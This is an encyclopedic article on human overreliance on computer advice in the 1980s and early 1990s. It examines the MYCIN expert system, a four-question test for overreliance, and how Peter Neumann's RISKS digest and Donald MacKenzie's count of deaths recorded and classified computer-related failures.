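# Human overreliance on computer advice in reported system failures, 1980s to early 1990s

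## Computers that gave advice in the 1980s, and what counts as relying on them too much

Overreliance on a computer means following it, or leaving it unchecked, more than its accuracy and the available evidence justify. It became a practical worry in the 1980s, when programs began to recommend drugs, warn pilots of faults and check engineers' designs. A program that recommends, warns or calculates but leaves the final decision to a person is a decision aid. Some people followed aids that were wrong, and accounts of the results began to accumulate. A case report is an account of a single failure, and can be anything from one line to a full official investigation. A number of case reports blame someone for believing the computer. To judge whether the blame is fair, readers need to know something about how the programs worked and understand clearly what the accusation means.

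### How an expert system reached its advice

The expert system, or knowledge-based system, was the decision aid most closely tied to the artificial intelligence of the period. It gave advice in a narrow field by applying stored rules taken from human specialists. The narrowness was deliberate, and Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) argued in *Expert Systems* that these programs often succeeded because of it. The best-known example, MYCIN, was developed at Stanford University in the 1970s and advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood.

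Suppose a physician consults a program like MYCIN about a patient who has a fever and a laboratory report that something is growing in the blood. The program prints questions, and the physician types answers of a word or two. The physician enters that the organism is a rod and that its Gram stain, a dye test that divides bacteria into two large groups, was negative. The organism also seems to live without oxygen, but the laboratory staff are not sure, so the physician gives that answer a certainty of 0.8.

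MYCIN grew to about 500 rules. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* includes Rule 036, under which an organism that is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic (living without oxygen) is probably *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.6. Certainty factors run from −1 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the lowest factor among its conditions, 0.8 in this example, to get 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Suppose a second, hypothetical rule added 0.4 for *Bacteroides* when the infection entered through the gut. Two supporting factors *a* and *b* combine as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so the total would rise to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69.

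MYCIN worked backwards from the goal of naming the organism. It retrieved the rules relevant to that goal and prompted the physician only for the information those rules needed. If the physician could not answer, it skipped the rule. An organism needed a score of 0.2 to stay on the list of candidates, so two rules worth 0.1 each, which combine to 0.19, were not enough. The program then selected treatment. In van Melle's sample session, about a 55-year-old man with gram-negative rods in his blood, MYCIN listed four candidate organisms and recommended one drug to cover them all, gentamicin, at 119 mg every eight hours for ten days, with a note to modify the dose in renal failure.

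The physician could type WHY at any question. Had the physician in the example done so when the program asked about oxygen, it would have printed Rule 036, marked the first two conditions as established, and shown that the third, if true, would point to *Bacteroides*. Typing HOW displayed the grounds for an earlier conclusion. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the user asks how the program established the Gram stain. The program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Such explanations repeat the rules and the user's own answers. They can expose a typing mistake or a rule that a specialist finds odd, but they add no independent check on the patient. In *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of their 1984 book on the project, MYCIN's designers conceded that the program could not justify its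 rules with the underlying medical theory.

The designers also acknowledged that the certainty figures sorted organisms only into rough groups. The order within a group depended too much on the subjective numbers in the rules to be taken precisely. One of van Melle's printed replies, for example, lists *E. coli* at 0.74 and *Bacteroides* at 0.7, but that difference was too small to rank them reliably. People writing rules could ignore even the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. The factor also combined the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving an organism untreated, so 0.74 did not mean a 74 percent probability. A physician at the terminal saw the figures to two decimal places without any of these explanations.

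### Where the rules ran out

In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984), a computer scientist at Stanford, described what MYCIN advised for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The program recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The antibiotic would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course was over. Cholera kills through loss of fluid, and the urgent treatment is to replace it. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but McCarthy pointed out that the program could not represent illness or death.

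McCarthy called such programs "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not recognise their own limits. Bobrow and colleagues traced this problem to the programs' structure, noting that MYCIN used short chains of reasoning and had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it. They added that the rules in such systems often did not state where the knowledge stopped applying, and that working this out was part of the builder's job.

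MYCIN did stop when given the name of a bacterium missing from its vocabulary, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, and replied "unrecognized response." But it could go wrong when an unfamiliar situation was described in words it recognized. McCarthy once told the program that a culture came from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and it accepted the answer. The designers, who recorded this in a footnote, had given it a rule that a male patient is not pregnant, but nothing connected that rule to amniotic fluid. A certainty figure doesn't help in such cases, because the program computed it only from the rules and the answers, without accounting for the chance that the case lay outside its field. The cholera advice looked like an ordinary recommendation and gave no sign that the case was beyond the program's limits.

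McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had some and understood the program's limitations. In McCarthy's view, a physician would presumably know that the patient's diarrhoea needed treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it. Specialists McCarthy consulted disagreed about selling MYCIN to doctors. Some had no objection as long as someone kept its medical knowledge current, while others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect its own limits. McCarthy suspected that the second view came partly from programmers' habit of assuming that their users are idiots.

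MYCIN performed well within its field. When outside experts rated treatments for a set of hard cases, they disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's own infectious-disease faculty. Such a record gives a user good reason to trust the program's next answer in that field, but it is not evidence about a case outside it, like cholera. The designers never carried out their plan to test MYCIN on the wards, so the cholera advice harmed nobody. The example shows the kind of advice a brittle program could give a physician, but not how physicians would have responded to it.

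### How many there were

Expert systems were in practical use by 1989, mostly outside medicine. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), a newsletter survey, estimated that the United States had several hundred medium to large working systems and several thousand smaller ones, many of them for help desks and for finding faults in equipment. Manufacturing accounted for about 34 percent of use, defence and other government agencies 24 percent, and finance 18 percent. Medicine was not listed separately, and few medical systems were in routine use. The newsletter called its method "less than scientific". Its staff asked vendors and some customers, then adjusted the answers until they roughly agreed, so the figures are reliable only to an order of magnitude. Sales of software for building expert systems are a worse guide to how many were in use,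 since the most popular package had sold some 60,000 copies, a large share of them to schools.

A few systems were used heavily. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check customers' orders and lay out the parts of each machine, and by 1986, according to Bobrow and colleagues, it handled more than 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 computers. XCON's early version made mistakes, and the company assigned people to trace each one to a wrong rule, a wrong parts list or a wrong entry. A bad configuration caused a delay while someone waited for parts, and customers report such delays. The industry as a whole grew more slowly than its promoters hoped. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, reprints a 1985 forecast that the market for expert systems would grow almost elevenfold by 1990, and concludes that the projections for the AI industry do not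 seem to have come true.

Most of the computers in the case reports of the period were therefore ordinary programs rather than expert systems, and they did different jobs.

### Advising, displaying and controlling

An advisory computer suggests a conclusion or a course of action and leaves the choice to a person. A physician using MYCIN answered its questions and then received its advice. Its designers later tried a different approach in ONCOCIN, a program for cancer treatment. The physician entered a plan first, and the program flagged it only if it was markedly worse than the program's own. Physicians who work this way form an opinion before seeing the computer's, but they may take the absence of a flag as approval.

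Other computers display information or calculate results. A radar screen, a dose calculation and a stress analysis of a roof give a person a picture or a number, and the person draws the conclusion. People may rely on such output more than on any recommendation, because it looks like a fact. Misreading a correct display is a different error from relying on it too much.

The third role is control. An autopilot flies the aircraft while the pilot watches and steps in if needed. The pilot may have hours to notice a failure or no time at all, and when there is no time, there is no advice to accept or refuse.

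Reports often use the phrase "computer error" for failures in any of these roles, partly because one installation can fill all of them. The same cockpit equipment may fly the aircraft, show its position and sound a warning. The role that matters in a given failure is the one the computer was filling at the time.

### The vocabulary, most of it later than the events

Researchers settled on terms for these failures mainly in the 1990s. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (overreliance) from disuse (ignoring or switching off a computer aid that was right or useful). They named false alarms as the common cause of disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper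 mills of the 1980s, some operators rejected automatic controllers and lost part of their benefit. Disuse matters here because a collection of accidents blamed on trusting computers would tend to leave out accidents that a distrusted computer could have prevented.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a computer's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues credit the phrase to Kathleen Mosier and co-workers, who studied pilots in a simulator. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who worked with Mosier, described its two forms in *Automation*, a report to NASA. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong computer advice despite available contrary evidence, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the computer did not point it out. Alberdi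 and colleagues illustrate omission with a radar operator who overlooks a target that the computer failed to highlight, but would have seen it without the computer.

Complacency means checking an automatic system too seldom because it has usually worked. The habit can go on for years without harm until the system fails. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency overlaps with automation bias and that attention is central to both.

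An investigator in 1983 could have called a crew complacent, but could not have said it showed automation bias, a term introduced later. Anyone who now applies the newer term to that crew is judging it in hindsight, from a record that someone else compiled for another purpose. The older term carries blame, and Alberdi and colleagues warn that both "complacency" and "over-reliance" can misstate the cause of an error. They cite Neville Moray's argument that the fault often lies in the tool's design, and Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon's suggestion that people may knowingly rely on an unreliable aid to save their attention for other work.

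### Four questions for each case

People apply the label "overreliance" in hindsight, so it needs to be checked against four questions. A case shows overreliance only if the answer to all four is yes.

1. Was the computer's output wrong or misleading?
2. Could the person have acted otherwise?
3. Was contrary evidence at hand in time?
4. Did the person follow the computer because the computer said so?

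The first question, about the computer's output, also covers cases where the computer gave no warning when one was due, or gave correct advice that left out something important. It excludes correct displays that someone misread, unless the layout made the mistake likely. The second question is whether the person had the time, authority and means to act differently. This excludes most cases in which a controlling machine failed suddenly. The third question counts only evidence the person could have obtained before deciding, not what investigators reconstructed later.

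Question four is the hardest to answer because it requires a reason, which a record of events may not contain. The best evidence is what people said or wrote at the time, or a comparison with what they did without a computer. Without such evidence, the same facts could also mean that the person was overloaded, obeyed a superior, or would have made the same mistake unaided. Alberdi and colleagues studied a program that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays and found that it increased some readers' errors on some cases, even where the readers reported distrusting it. One explanation they propose is that readers spend time dismissing false marks and have less left for the rest of the image. If a reader missed a cancer this way, the computer would have helped cause the error even though the reader did not defer to it. Where a report gives no reason, question four stays open and the case is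 a possible instance of overreliance.

An invented case based on the cholera patient meets the test for overreliance. The physician enters the organism into the program, reads the advice and orders two weeks of tetracycline. The physician has also read the nurse's bedside chart, which records litres of watery stool and falling blood pressure, but no one orders fluids. The physician's note reads, "Treated as per program; no other measures advised." The advice was misleading because it left out the most important treatment. The chart showed in time that the patient needed more than the drug, and the physician had the authority to order fluids, which were in the store room. According to the note, the physician did nothing more because the program advised nothing more. This is an error of omission, though the drug was a reasonable choice.

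In the second case, also invented, the laboratory's computer has attached another patient's culture result to the record. The organism is common and fits the symptoms. The physician enters it into the program and prescribes the standard drug that the program recommends. The drug does not work on the real infection, and the patient dies the same night, before a repeat culture could have grown. The output was wrong, and the physician was free to prescribe something else but followed the recommendation because it came from the computer. However, the physician had no available evidence against it, so the case fails on the third question. The cause was a fault in the records, and the trust was reasonable. The answer to that question would have changed if the patient had lived three more days, getting steadily worse on the drug, and no one had ordered a second culture.

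## How computer failures were reported, collected and counted

The physician's note in the invented cholera case explains why no one ordered fluids. Real case reports from the 1980s seldom include such an explanation, and many are one line long. Anyone studying them across industries depends largely on the collection of Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, a research institute in California. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), called it the only international database that covered every sector. The way Neumann gathered, shortened and labelled the reports therefore affects what they can show about overreliance.

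### From a newspaper story to a single line

Neumann founded *Software Engineering Notes* in 1976 as a newsletter of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. He occasionally mentioned computer mishaps in his letter from the editor. The number of reports grew sharply in the early 1980s, and in August 1985 he began moderating RISKS, an online digest of computer-related dangers.

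The digest began as a political compromise, according to *The Dean of Disaster* (1993), Garfinkel's interview with Neumann. Some members of the ACM's council wanted the society to condemn President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, as too risky, but the rest of the council disliked the idea. The society's president, Adele Goldberg, instead asked Neumann to set up a public forum on the risks of computers. By 1993 he was sending out two to four issues a week. He put the readership at around 100,000 but said he had no way of knowing.

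Typically, a reader saw a newspaper story and e-mailed a summary. Neumann selected and edited the messages, sometimes added comments in square brackets, and sent out the issue. Highlights reappeared in *Software Engineering Notes* under the heading "Risks to the Public". For decades he also kept a cumulative index that summarized each case in about a line. MacKenzie found that only a minority of reports came from the sender's own experience, and that these almost always described less serious incidents.

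In *Computer-Related Risks*, Neumann (1995) discussed many of the cases at greater length, arranging them mainly by field and type of harm, with sections on civil aviation, medicine, fraud and elections. One section is titled "Trust in Computer-Related Systems and in People". The book never had a second edition because new cases arrived too fast for print. In an online supplement with the same title, Neumann (1999) reported many new instances of old problems but relatively few new types.

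The second issue of the digest, Neumann (1985), *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, illustrates what a report contained. It opens with Neumann's summaries of recent press stories. One concerns a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant that injured 135 people. Nobody had yet programmed the plant's computer to recognise the chemical involved, aldicarb oxime. The operator took the program's results to mean methyl isocyanate, the gas that had leaked at Bhopal. The plant also notified the county's emergency services 20 minutes late.

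This could be a case of overreliance, but the summary is too short to tell. It does not make clear whether the program pointed to the wrong gas or the operator misread the display, and it gives no information about other instruments, the time available or the operator's reasons. A reader could not confidently answer any of the four-part test's questions from the summary. The newspaper stories or an official inquiry might supply the answers.

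Some incidents never reached the digest. In the same issue, a reader named Scott Rose described a severed cable that had cut off radar data to the air traffic control centre at Aurora, Illinois. The system went up and down repeatedly, and there were several close calls. The *New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* had both covered the incident, but nobody had sent it in. Rose suspected that each reader had assumed a dozen others would. Because the digest relied on volunteers, a case may be missing from it only because nobody reported it.

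### How far anyone checked

By the 1990s the digest had a standing rule that contributions should be relevant, sound, in good taste and objective. The rule appears in the heading of *RISKS DIGEST 14.25*, which carries an essay by Kling (1993). Readers did much of the checking by writing in to dispute what they had read. MacKenzie noted that *Software Engineering Notes* often published corrections. He found that deaths that had looked computer-related turned out not to be reasonably often.

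One doubtful report stayed in circulation after a reader challenged it. In January 1985 *Software Engineering Notes* carried a line about a Chinese computer builder electrocuted by his "jealous" machine after he built a newer one. Neumann repeated it in his list of failures. A reader, Bob Carter, objected that it was a tabloid-style joke and did not belong in a serious list. Neumann admitted that he sometimes joked, but replied that a Chinese engineer did appear to have died. Nine years later MacKenzie included an electrocution in China in his count of deaths, citing the same page of the newsletter. He listed the cause as "unclear" and rated the data "very poor".

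The introduction to Neumann's index, *Illustrative Risks to the Public in the Use of Computer Systems* (2015), explains that some incidents are well documented, others need further study, and a few are of questionable authenticity. Neumann labelled these few "bogus???". One is a $28.8 million fraud that someone supposedly committed on Wall Street while the audit trail was switched off. It first appeared in the newsletter in 1987, and the 2015 index still lists it with that label, so whether it happened was still unsettled 28 years later. Items without the label may also be unverified, because Neumann did not label those that merely needed more study.

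### What the letter codes recorded

Neumann put one or more symbols in front of most entries in the index. Some describe the harm. An exclamation mark means that someone died, an asterisk that lives were or could have been at risk, and a dollar sign that someone lost money or other resources. Others describe the cause:

- *f* is a flaw in the design or in the way someone built it.
- *m* is a hardware malfunction, and *M* is electronic or other interference.
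- *r*, *d* and *e* are problems with requirements, development, and later maintenance or upgrades.
- *H* is intentional misuse by a person.
- *h* is accidental misuse or other inadvertence.
- *i* is misinterpretation, confusion or human error at the interface between person and machine, and includes bad documentation.

There is even a letter for animals, *a*, which Neumann needed for the squirrels that halted trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange. He had no letter for trust in a wrong answer. The nearest are *h* and *i*, and he used the two together for very different events:

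| What happened | Neumann's code |
|---|---|
| A driver relied on a car navigation system and ended up inside a supermarket | \*hi(f?) |
| A typing error in a mail-order price cost a company over $2 million | $hi |
| A five-year-old boy died after an emergency operator in San Francisco failed to press a button | !hi |
| A discussion of doctors' dependence on computers | \*hi, with V, S and P as well |
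| An item on the risks of trusting Google | - |

The San Francisco death dates from the 1980s and the other entries from the early 2000s. Only the driver's entry looks like a possible case of overreliance on a wrong answer, and it is marked *hi*, the same code as a typing error. A count of every *hi* in the index would therefore include human slips of all kinds. The item on trusting Google is marked with a dash, Neumann's symbol for a problem that fits none of his other categories.

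In a survey of healthcare risks, *Position Paper*, Neumann (2024) warned of an "increasing overdependence on untrustworthy technology". But he was referring to society as a whole, and he did not sort individual cases by overdependence. He meant the index to help people build better systems, and engineers care more about whether a fault lay in the requirements or the hardware than about whether the user believed the output.

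The index's only heading for artificial intelligence, "Robots and Artificial Intelligence", lists mostly robot accidents. An accident such as a robot arm striking a worker doesn't involve anyone following a computer's advice, so the heading is a poor guide to failures of expert systems. The digest discussed advisory programs as early as its second issue, when a reader, Art Smith, asked whether the doctor, the program's author or its publisher would be to blame if a diagnostic program led a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Smith was asking about a future problem and had no case to report.

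### MacKenzie's count of the dead

In 1994 MacKenzie published the first serious attempt to turn this material into figures. He tried to count all deaths worldwide from computer-related accidents up to the end of 1992. He left out injuries because newspapers report deaths more reliably and because a death often leads to a formal inquiry.

He defined a computer broadly, as any programmable electronic device, including industrial robots and pacemakers. He counted a death as "related" to a computer if the computer was causally important, even if it was not the only cause and had not malfunctioned. He excluded people killed by weapons that worked as intended and civilian bystanders killed in attacks on military targets, but included deaths on airliners shot down by mistake.

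MacKenzie also included accidents in which "false confidence in computer systems", or a misunderstanding of them, seemed a dominant reason why operators did something they would otherwise have avoided. This criterion is close to overreliance and to the fourth question of the test, which asks whether the person acted because of the computer's advice. MacKenzie used it only to decide which accidents to include and did not count those accidents separately, so the study gives no figure for deaths from false confidence.

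To find cases, he read every issue of *Software Engineering Notes* and checked his list against Neumann's indexes. He then looked for an official inquiry or independent investigation of each accident and, if he found neither, for the original press report. If he could find nothing reliable, he usually kept the case and graded the quality of the data so that critical readers could exclude it.

The total came to 1,075 deaths, plus an unknown number among cancer patients at a hospital in North Staffordshire, England, who had received too little radiation. Many of these patients would have died anyway, and the best clinical estimate put the deaths caused by the error in the "tens". MacKenzie gave the overall figure as 1,100 ± 1,000. The margin is his own judgement, not a statistical calculation. A strict critic could reject most of the cases, but MacKenzie thought only bizarre definitions would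 bring the total much below 100. Unreported deaths might add about another 1,000.

He expected the largest gap to be in factories, where a single death may attract little attention and the employer may not want publicity. Through contacts at robot manufacturers and Britain's Health and Safety Executive, he checked how well the newsletter had covered such accidents. It had covered robot deaths reasonably well, probably because newspapers liked robot stories, but had missed many deaths involving other computer-controlled machinery. His sources were also mostly in English, and he found suspiciously few cases from the Soviet bloc. The study excluded injuries. In one set of British accidents with computer-controlled industrial equipment, there were 14 major and 40 minor injuries for every death.

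MacKenzie then sorted the deaths by their main computer-related cause:

| Main cause | Deaths | What the group contains |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causes | 48 | Nearly all attributed to electromagnetic interference |
| Software error | 30 | Two deaths from the Therac-25 radiation machine and 28 from a missile defence failure |
| Human-computer interaction | 988 plus "tens" | Aircraft, warships, radiotherapy, robots and other automated plant |
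| Insufficient data | 9 | Includes one drug overdose with a possible expert-system error |

### Why 988 deaths are not 988 cases of overreliance

Human-computer interaction accounts for 92 percent of the 1,075 deaths. This category covers any breakdown between a person and a machine, and many of these did not involve anyone accepting a wrong answer from a computer, so the 92 percent is not the share of deaths caused by people trusting computers.

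Thirty-two of the deaths involved robots and other automated machinery. The most common danger was entering or reaching into a machine that had stopped but still had power. Workers who did this may have been too confident that the machine would stay still, but they were not following its advice. Another 87 people died when an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992. The investigators' main hypothesis was that the pilots meant to set a gentle angle of descent but instead set a very steep rate. If so, the computer carried out an instruction that the crew had entered by mistake. The crew of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, believed the aircraft was descending while the ship's computer correctly tracked it as climbing.

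Other cases are closer to overreliance. In 1983 a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace and a fighter shot it down. Flight data released later suggested that the autopilot had been following the compass instead of the navigation system, a simple mistake that nobody had noticed. MacKenzie suggested that these navigation systems had become so dependable that crews perhaps relied on them too much and did not always check other sources. That would be complacency, and the suggestion is reasonable, but a record of the aircraft's heading cannot show what its crew were thinking, so the fourth question remains unanswered.

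Three large accidents also dominate the figures. An airliner crash in Antarctica in 1979 killed 257 people, the Korean airliner 269 and the Iranian airliner 290. Together they account for 816 of the 988 interaction deaths, or 83 percent. Without them, the total falls to 259 deaths and the share due to interaction drops from 92 to 66 percent. Moving only the Iranian airliner into another category would cut the share to 65 percent. Counting deaths weights each accident by the number of people on board, so the same navigation mistake counts once if the pilot is alone and more than 250 times in a full airliner, although the number of people who trusted the equipment may be the same.

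The way investigators find causes may also inflate the interaction category. A broken part often survives a crash, but a software error or stray radio signal usually leaves no physical trace, and MacKenzie suspected that both were underreported. He also quoted Martyn Thomas, a computer safety specialist, who suggested that investigators are more than twice as likely to blame a pilot who died in the crash. Some accidents listed under interaction may therefore have involved an undetected technical fault. Conversely, MacKenzie pointed out that the deaths he listed under software error also involved decisions by people and organisations.

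He concluded that technical failure alone had seldom caused a computer-related death, and he thought this reasonably robust despite the poor data. The figures support him on that point, since two-thirds of the deaths are classed under interaction even when the three largest accidents are excluded. They do not measure how many operators were given a wrong answer, had evidence against it and followed it anyway.

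MacKenzie thought trust was a danger. He argued that pilots can be expected to stop checking other information after thousands of hours of faultless operation. Software was full of errors, yet in his data it had killed few people. He attributed this apparent paradox to designers who considered computers dangerous and added backups and mechanical safeguards. If users came to believe computers were safe, that belief could make computers dangerous.

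### Six reports out of 10,000 consultations

Even a complete and accurate file of accidents would misrepresent how users behave. Suppose a decision aid gives advice in 10,000 consultations and is wrong in 100. Users follow the wrong advice in 60 of those cases and correct it in the other 40. Six of the 60 lead to harm that someone reports.

All six reports describe a user who followed the computer. Someone who had only the reports might conclude that users always do so, although they caught 40 of the 100 errors. Those 40 corrections were not reported because nothing bad happened. The other 54 errors that users followed are also missing from the reports, either because they did no harm or because nobody reported the harm.

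The number of reports equals the number of wrong answers, multiplied by the share that users follow and by the share of those that end in reported harm. If a system gives 100 wrong answers, users follow 60 of them, and 10% of those end in reported harm, there will be six reports. If far more alert users follow only 12 of the 100, but work in a more dangerous setting where half of those end in reported harm, there will also be six. The two sets of reports could look exactly alike. With 100 errors and six reports, users might have followed as few as six of the errors or as many as all 100.

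Following a wrong answer is also not always overreliance. Some of the 60 users may have had no evidence against the advice, like the physician in the earlier example whose patient died before a second culture could grow. If 45 of the 60 had no such evidence, at most 15 relied on the computer too much. The six reports might include several of those 15 or none.

To include disuse in the same example, suppose that users rejected 200 of the aid's 9,900 correct answers and that ten patients were harmed as a result. An investigator would probably describe those ten cases as physicians' mistakes, and nobody would send them to a digest of computer risks. The file would contain six cases of overreliance and none of disuse, even though disuse had done more harm.

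The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), a reference work on safety at work, notes that computer failures become public only when they are of general interest. Neumann knew of other cases that had never come to light. He marked beneficial outcomes with a plus sign and invited readers to send in more successes, but failures far outnumbered them. MacKenzie found no well-documented death before 1978, but he acknowledged that this might be partly because the newsletter had only just begun to collect such reports.

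To work out a rate, an analyst would need to know how often people used the systems, but MacKenzie had no totals for hours flown, patients treated or shifts worked beside robots. He also lacked figures for the same work done without computers, which do not exist in some fields, such as missile defence. He could only compare the computer-related deaths with the 4,274 people who died in traffic accidents in the United Kingdom in 1992 alone, and he concluded that computers had not yet been a major cause of death. The engineer Eric Laithwaite thought this too obvious to be worth saying in his review of the book, *Hi-tech, low tech, best tech*. The comparison is also of little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular machine, because it does not account for how much the machines were used.

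Selection matters less when the aim is to find out whether something can happen. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a trained person followed the computer despite good evidence against it. A full investigation with recordings and interviews may answer all four questions for that person. The six reports also show that users followed at least six wrong answers.

### The collections in 2026

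The AI Incident Database, a public website, is a present-day counterpart to Neumann's index. People can submit reports of harm or near-harm involving AI, and editors turn them into numbered incidents. The numbers had reached 1,374 by 21 February 2026, but this is not a count of events, because the editors group similar cases with the same system, causes and harms as "variants" of the first incident reported.

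AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) concerns a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An automatic alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, set off a protocol that included intravenous fluids for a dialysis patient. A nurse objected that the fluids could be dangerous, and a physician ordered a different treatment. A file of accidents would leave out this incident, as it would the 40 corrections in the example. The database also accepts near-harm, so it can sometimes record people who did not defer to the computer.

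The entry otherwise has the same weaknesses as the older reports. It rests on a single magazine article, which dated the episode only to "a few years" earlier. The editors used the article's publication date instead, so the episode appears under 2026 when incidents are plotted by year. The entry also lists patients among those allegedly harmed, although the physician stepped in before this patient came to harm.

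The database classifies incidents in more detail than Neumann's letters do. It uses a scheme from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with seven domains of risk. One domain, human-computer interaction, includes a category for overreliance. A program classified the Nevada incident as "lack of capability or robustness". That label is fair for an alert that did not suit the patient, but it does not show that the nurse questioned the alert. A researcher would still have to read the reports one by one to compare people who resisted a computer's advice with people who followed it.

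RISKS has stopped publishing, at least for now. Neumann had warned in the 2015 index that it was taking more and more work to maintain and that many recent cases were missing. He moderated the digest until the issue of 12 April 2026 and died that May at 93. The *New York Times* obituary, *Peter G. Neumann, Who Warned of Computer Security Risks, Dies at 93*, put the total at 3,195 issues. On 25 August the list's owner told subscribers of *The RISKS Forum Mailing List* that a group of Neumann's friends and fellow researchers was exploring "possible paths forward".

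## Reports about expert systems and medical advice programs

Very few entries in Neumann's index from the 1980s and early 1990s concern medical advice from a computer. The five that come closest to describing overreliance date from 1985 to 1992. Each is one line long and cites an issue of *Software Engineering Notes*, which may contain a longer account. One line rarely gives enough information to answer more than the first question of the four-part test.

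### What the index entries can support

The Nevada entry reads "AI medical system in Nevada gave wrong diagnosis, overdose". Neumann took it from the April 1986 issue, which carried his column of risks (pages 2 to 17, according to the bibliography dblp). The entry does not identify the hospital, program or drug, or describe what happened to the patient. The program might have recommended the overdose, a physician might have chosen the dose after accepting the wrong diagnosis, or someone might have misread a correct figure. Neumann marked the case with letters for a design flaw and for confusion between person and machine, but these do not show which explanation is right.

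He did not mark the case as fatal. MacKenzie's count of deaths includes a drug overdose that may have involved an expert-system error. He filed it under insufficient data, and it is unclear whether it was the same event. The Nevada entry supports a yes to the first question because the diagnosis was wrong. It contains no evidence about whether the user was free to decide otherwise, what signs pointed against the diagnosis, or why anyone accepted it.

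The dementia entry, from October 1991, reads "Overseeing dementia patients by computer: conflicting advice". This could mean that a program gave carers contradictory instructions, or that specialists disagreed about using a computer for this work at all. Neumann coded the entry as a flaw with a possible danger to life, which favours the first reading. The entry does not show whether a carer followed the advice.

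In July 1992 the newsletter carried an item about medical software that failed to identify British women at high risk of cancer. This may have been overreliance, in the form of an error of omission. But the item is also compatible with doctors having good reason to trust the result because they had no other way to work out the risk.

Another entry, from April 1990, describes a blood test reported as "normal" for a man born in 1889 because the computer read his birth year as 1989. The patient's old age was evidence that the computer was wrong. The entry does not record whether anyone accepted the result before someone noticed the mistake.

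In the remaining case, the earliest and worst, a woman killed her daughter and tried to kill her son and herself after a false report that all three had an incurable disease. Neumann wrote in the index that "computer error" was blamed, using quotation marks around the phrase. In RISKS Forum's *RISKS-1.6* (6 September 1985), he attributed the false diagnosis to the computer program itself. Both versions refer to the July 1985 issue of the newsletter, but they make different claims. "Computer error" can mean that a clerk attached a laboratory result to the wrong name, a program mixed up two records, or a diagnostic program reached a wrong conclusion, and only the last is bad medical advice.

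If a computer did produce the report, its output was wrong. Nobody forced the woman to act on it, although a parent who believes such news may be in no state to consider alternatives. The third question depends on whether she could have obtained a second test or opinion, but neither version includes this or her reasons for believing the report. She may have trusted it because a doctor delivered it, without knowing that a computer was involved. The case is therefore only a possible instance of overreliance.

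A reader, Dave Brandin, complained that the digest was overwhelmingly negative about computers and asked for some good news. Neumann replied with a newspaper story about a program that greatly reduced the number of heart patients whose disease went undetected. But he argued that if doctors trust the program more because it misses fewer cases, they may be less likely to catch a case that it does miss.

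The killing illustrates that argument poorly, because the false report was of a disease that was not there, while a heart program that misses a case fails to report a disease that is. The argument is sound as far as it goes. Users who check an accurate program less will lose part of the benefit of its accuracy, but they end up worse off only if the errors they stop catching outnumber the errors the better program avoids. Three months later, readers of the digest argued over much the same point about pharmacies.

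### The fear that pharmacists would stop checking

Dave Platt began the discussion with a message on 10 December 1985. Cooper (1985), in *The Automated Pharmacy*, reposted it to a medical newsgroup six days later, hoping to hear from doctors and pharmacists. Platt had noticed that more and more pharmacies were keeping customers' prescriptions on a computer. When a new prescription conflicted with a drug the customer already took, the program alerted the pharmacist, who would presumably ring the doctor. This was useful because two specialists treating the same patient might not know about each other's prescriptions.

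Platt wanted to know where the list of conflicts came from and how complete it was. He asked whether it covered pregnancy and side effects, and whether the program could warn an asthma patient about one brand of antibiotic that contained a sulphite preservative. Customers might go without a necessary drug because of a false warning, or take a dangerous combination because the program missed a conflict. He also asked whether doctors, pharmacists and customers would come to depend on the program instead of studying the issues themselves. The pharmacy program was a step closer to the consumer than tools such as MYCIN, and Platt thought people might be more inclined to accept its advice without question.

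Computers and Society Digest (1985) reprinted three replies at length. Richard Lamson, answering the question about completeness, wrote that data on interactions were very sparse even for pairs of drugs, and that nobody had adequately tested many common combinations. He added that manufacturers were afraid to test drugs on pregnant women, and left women of childbearing age out of many trials in case they became pregnant.

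Elizabeth Willey was certain that pharmacists would become dependent on the program and stop noticing drug conflicts themselves, because "people are essentially lazy". She suggested using the program to teach them. It would report that two of the patient's current drugs would react badly with the new one, then ask the pharmacist to name them. Neumann added a joke in which the pharmacist does not know the answer and is too embarrassed to admit it, and the patient dies. Her remedy does carry a risk of this kind, since a program that withholds an answer to keep its user in practice may withhold it when the patient needs it.

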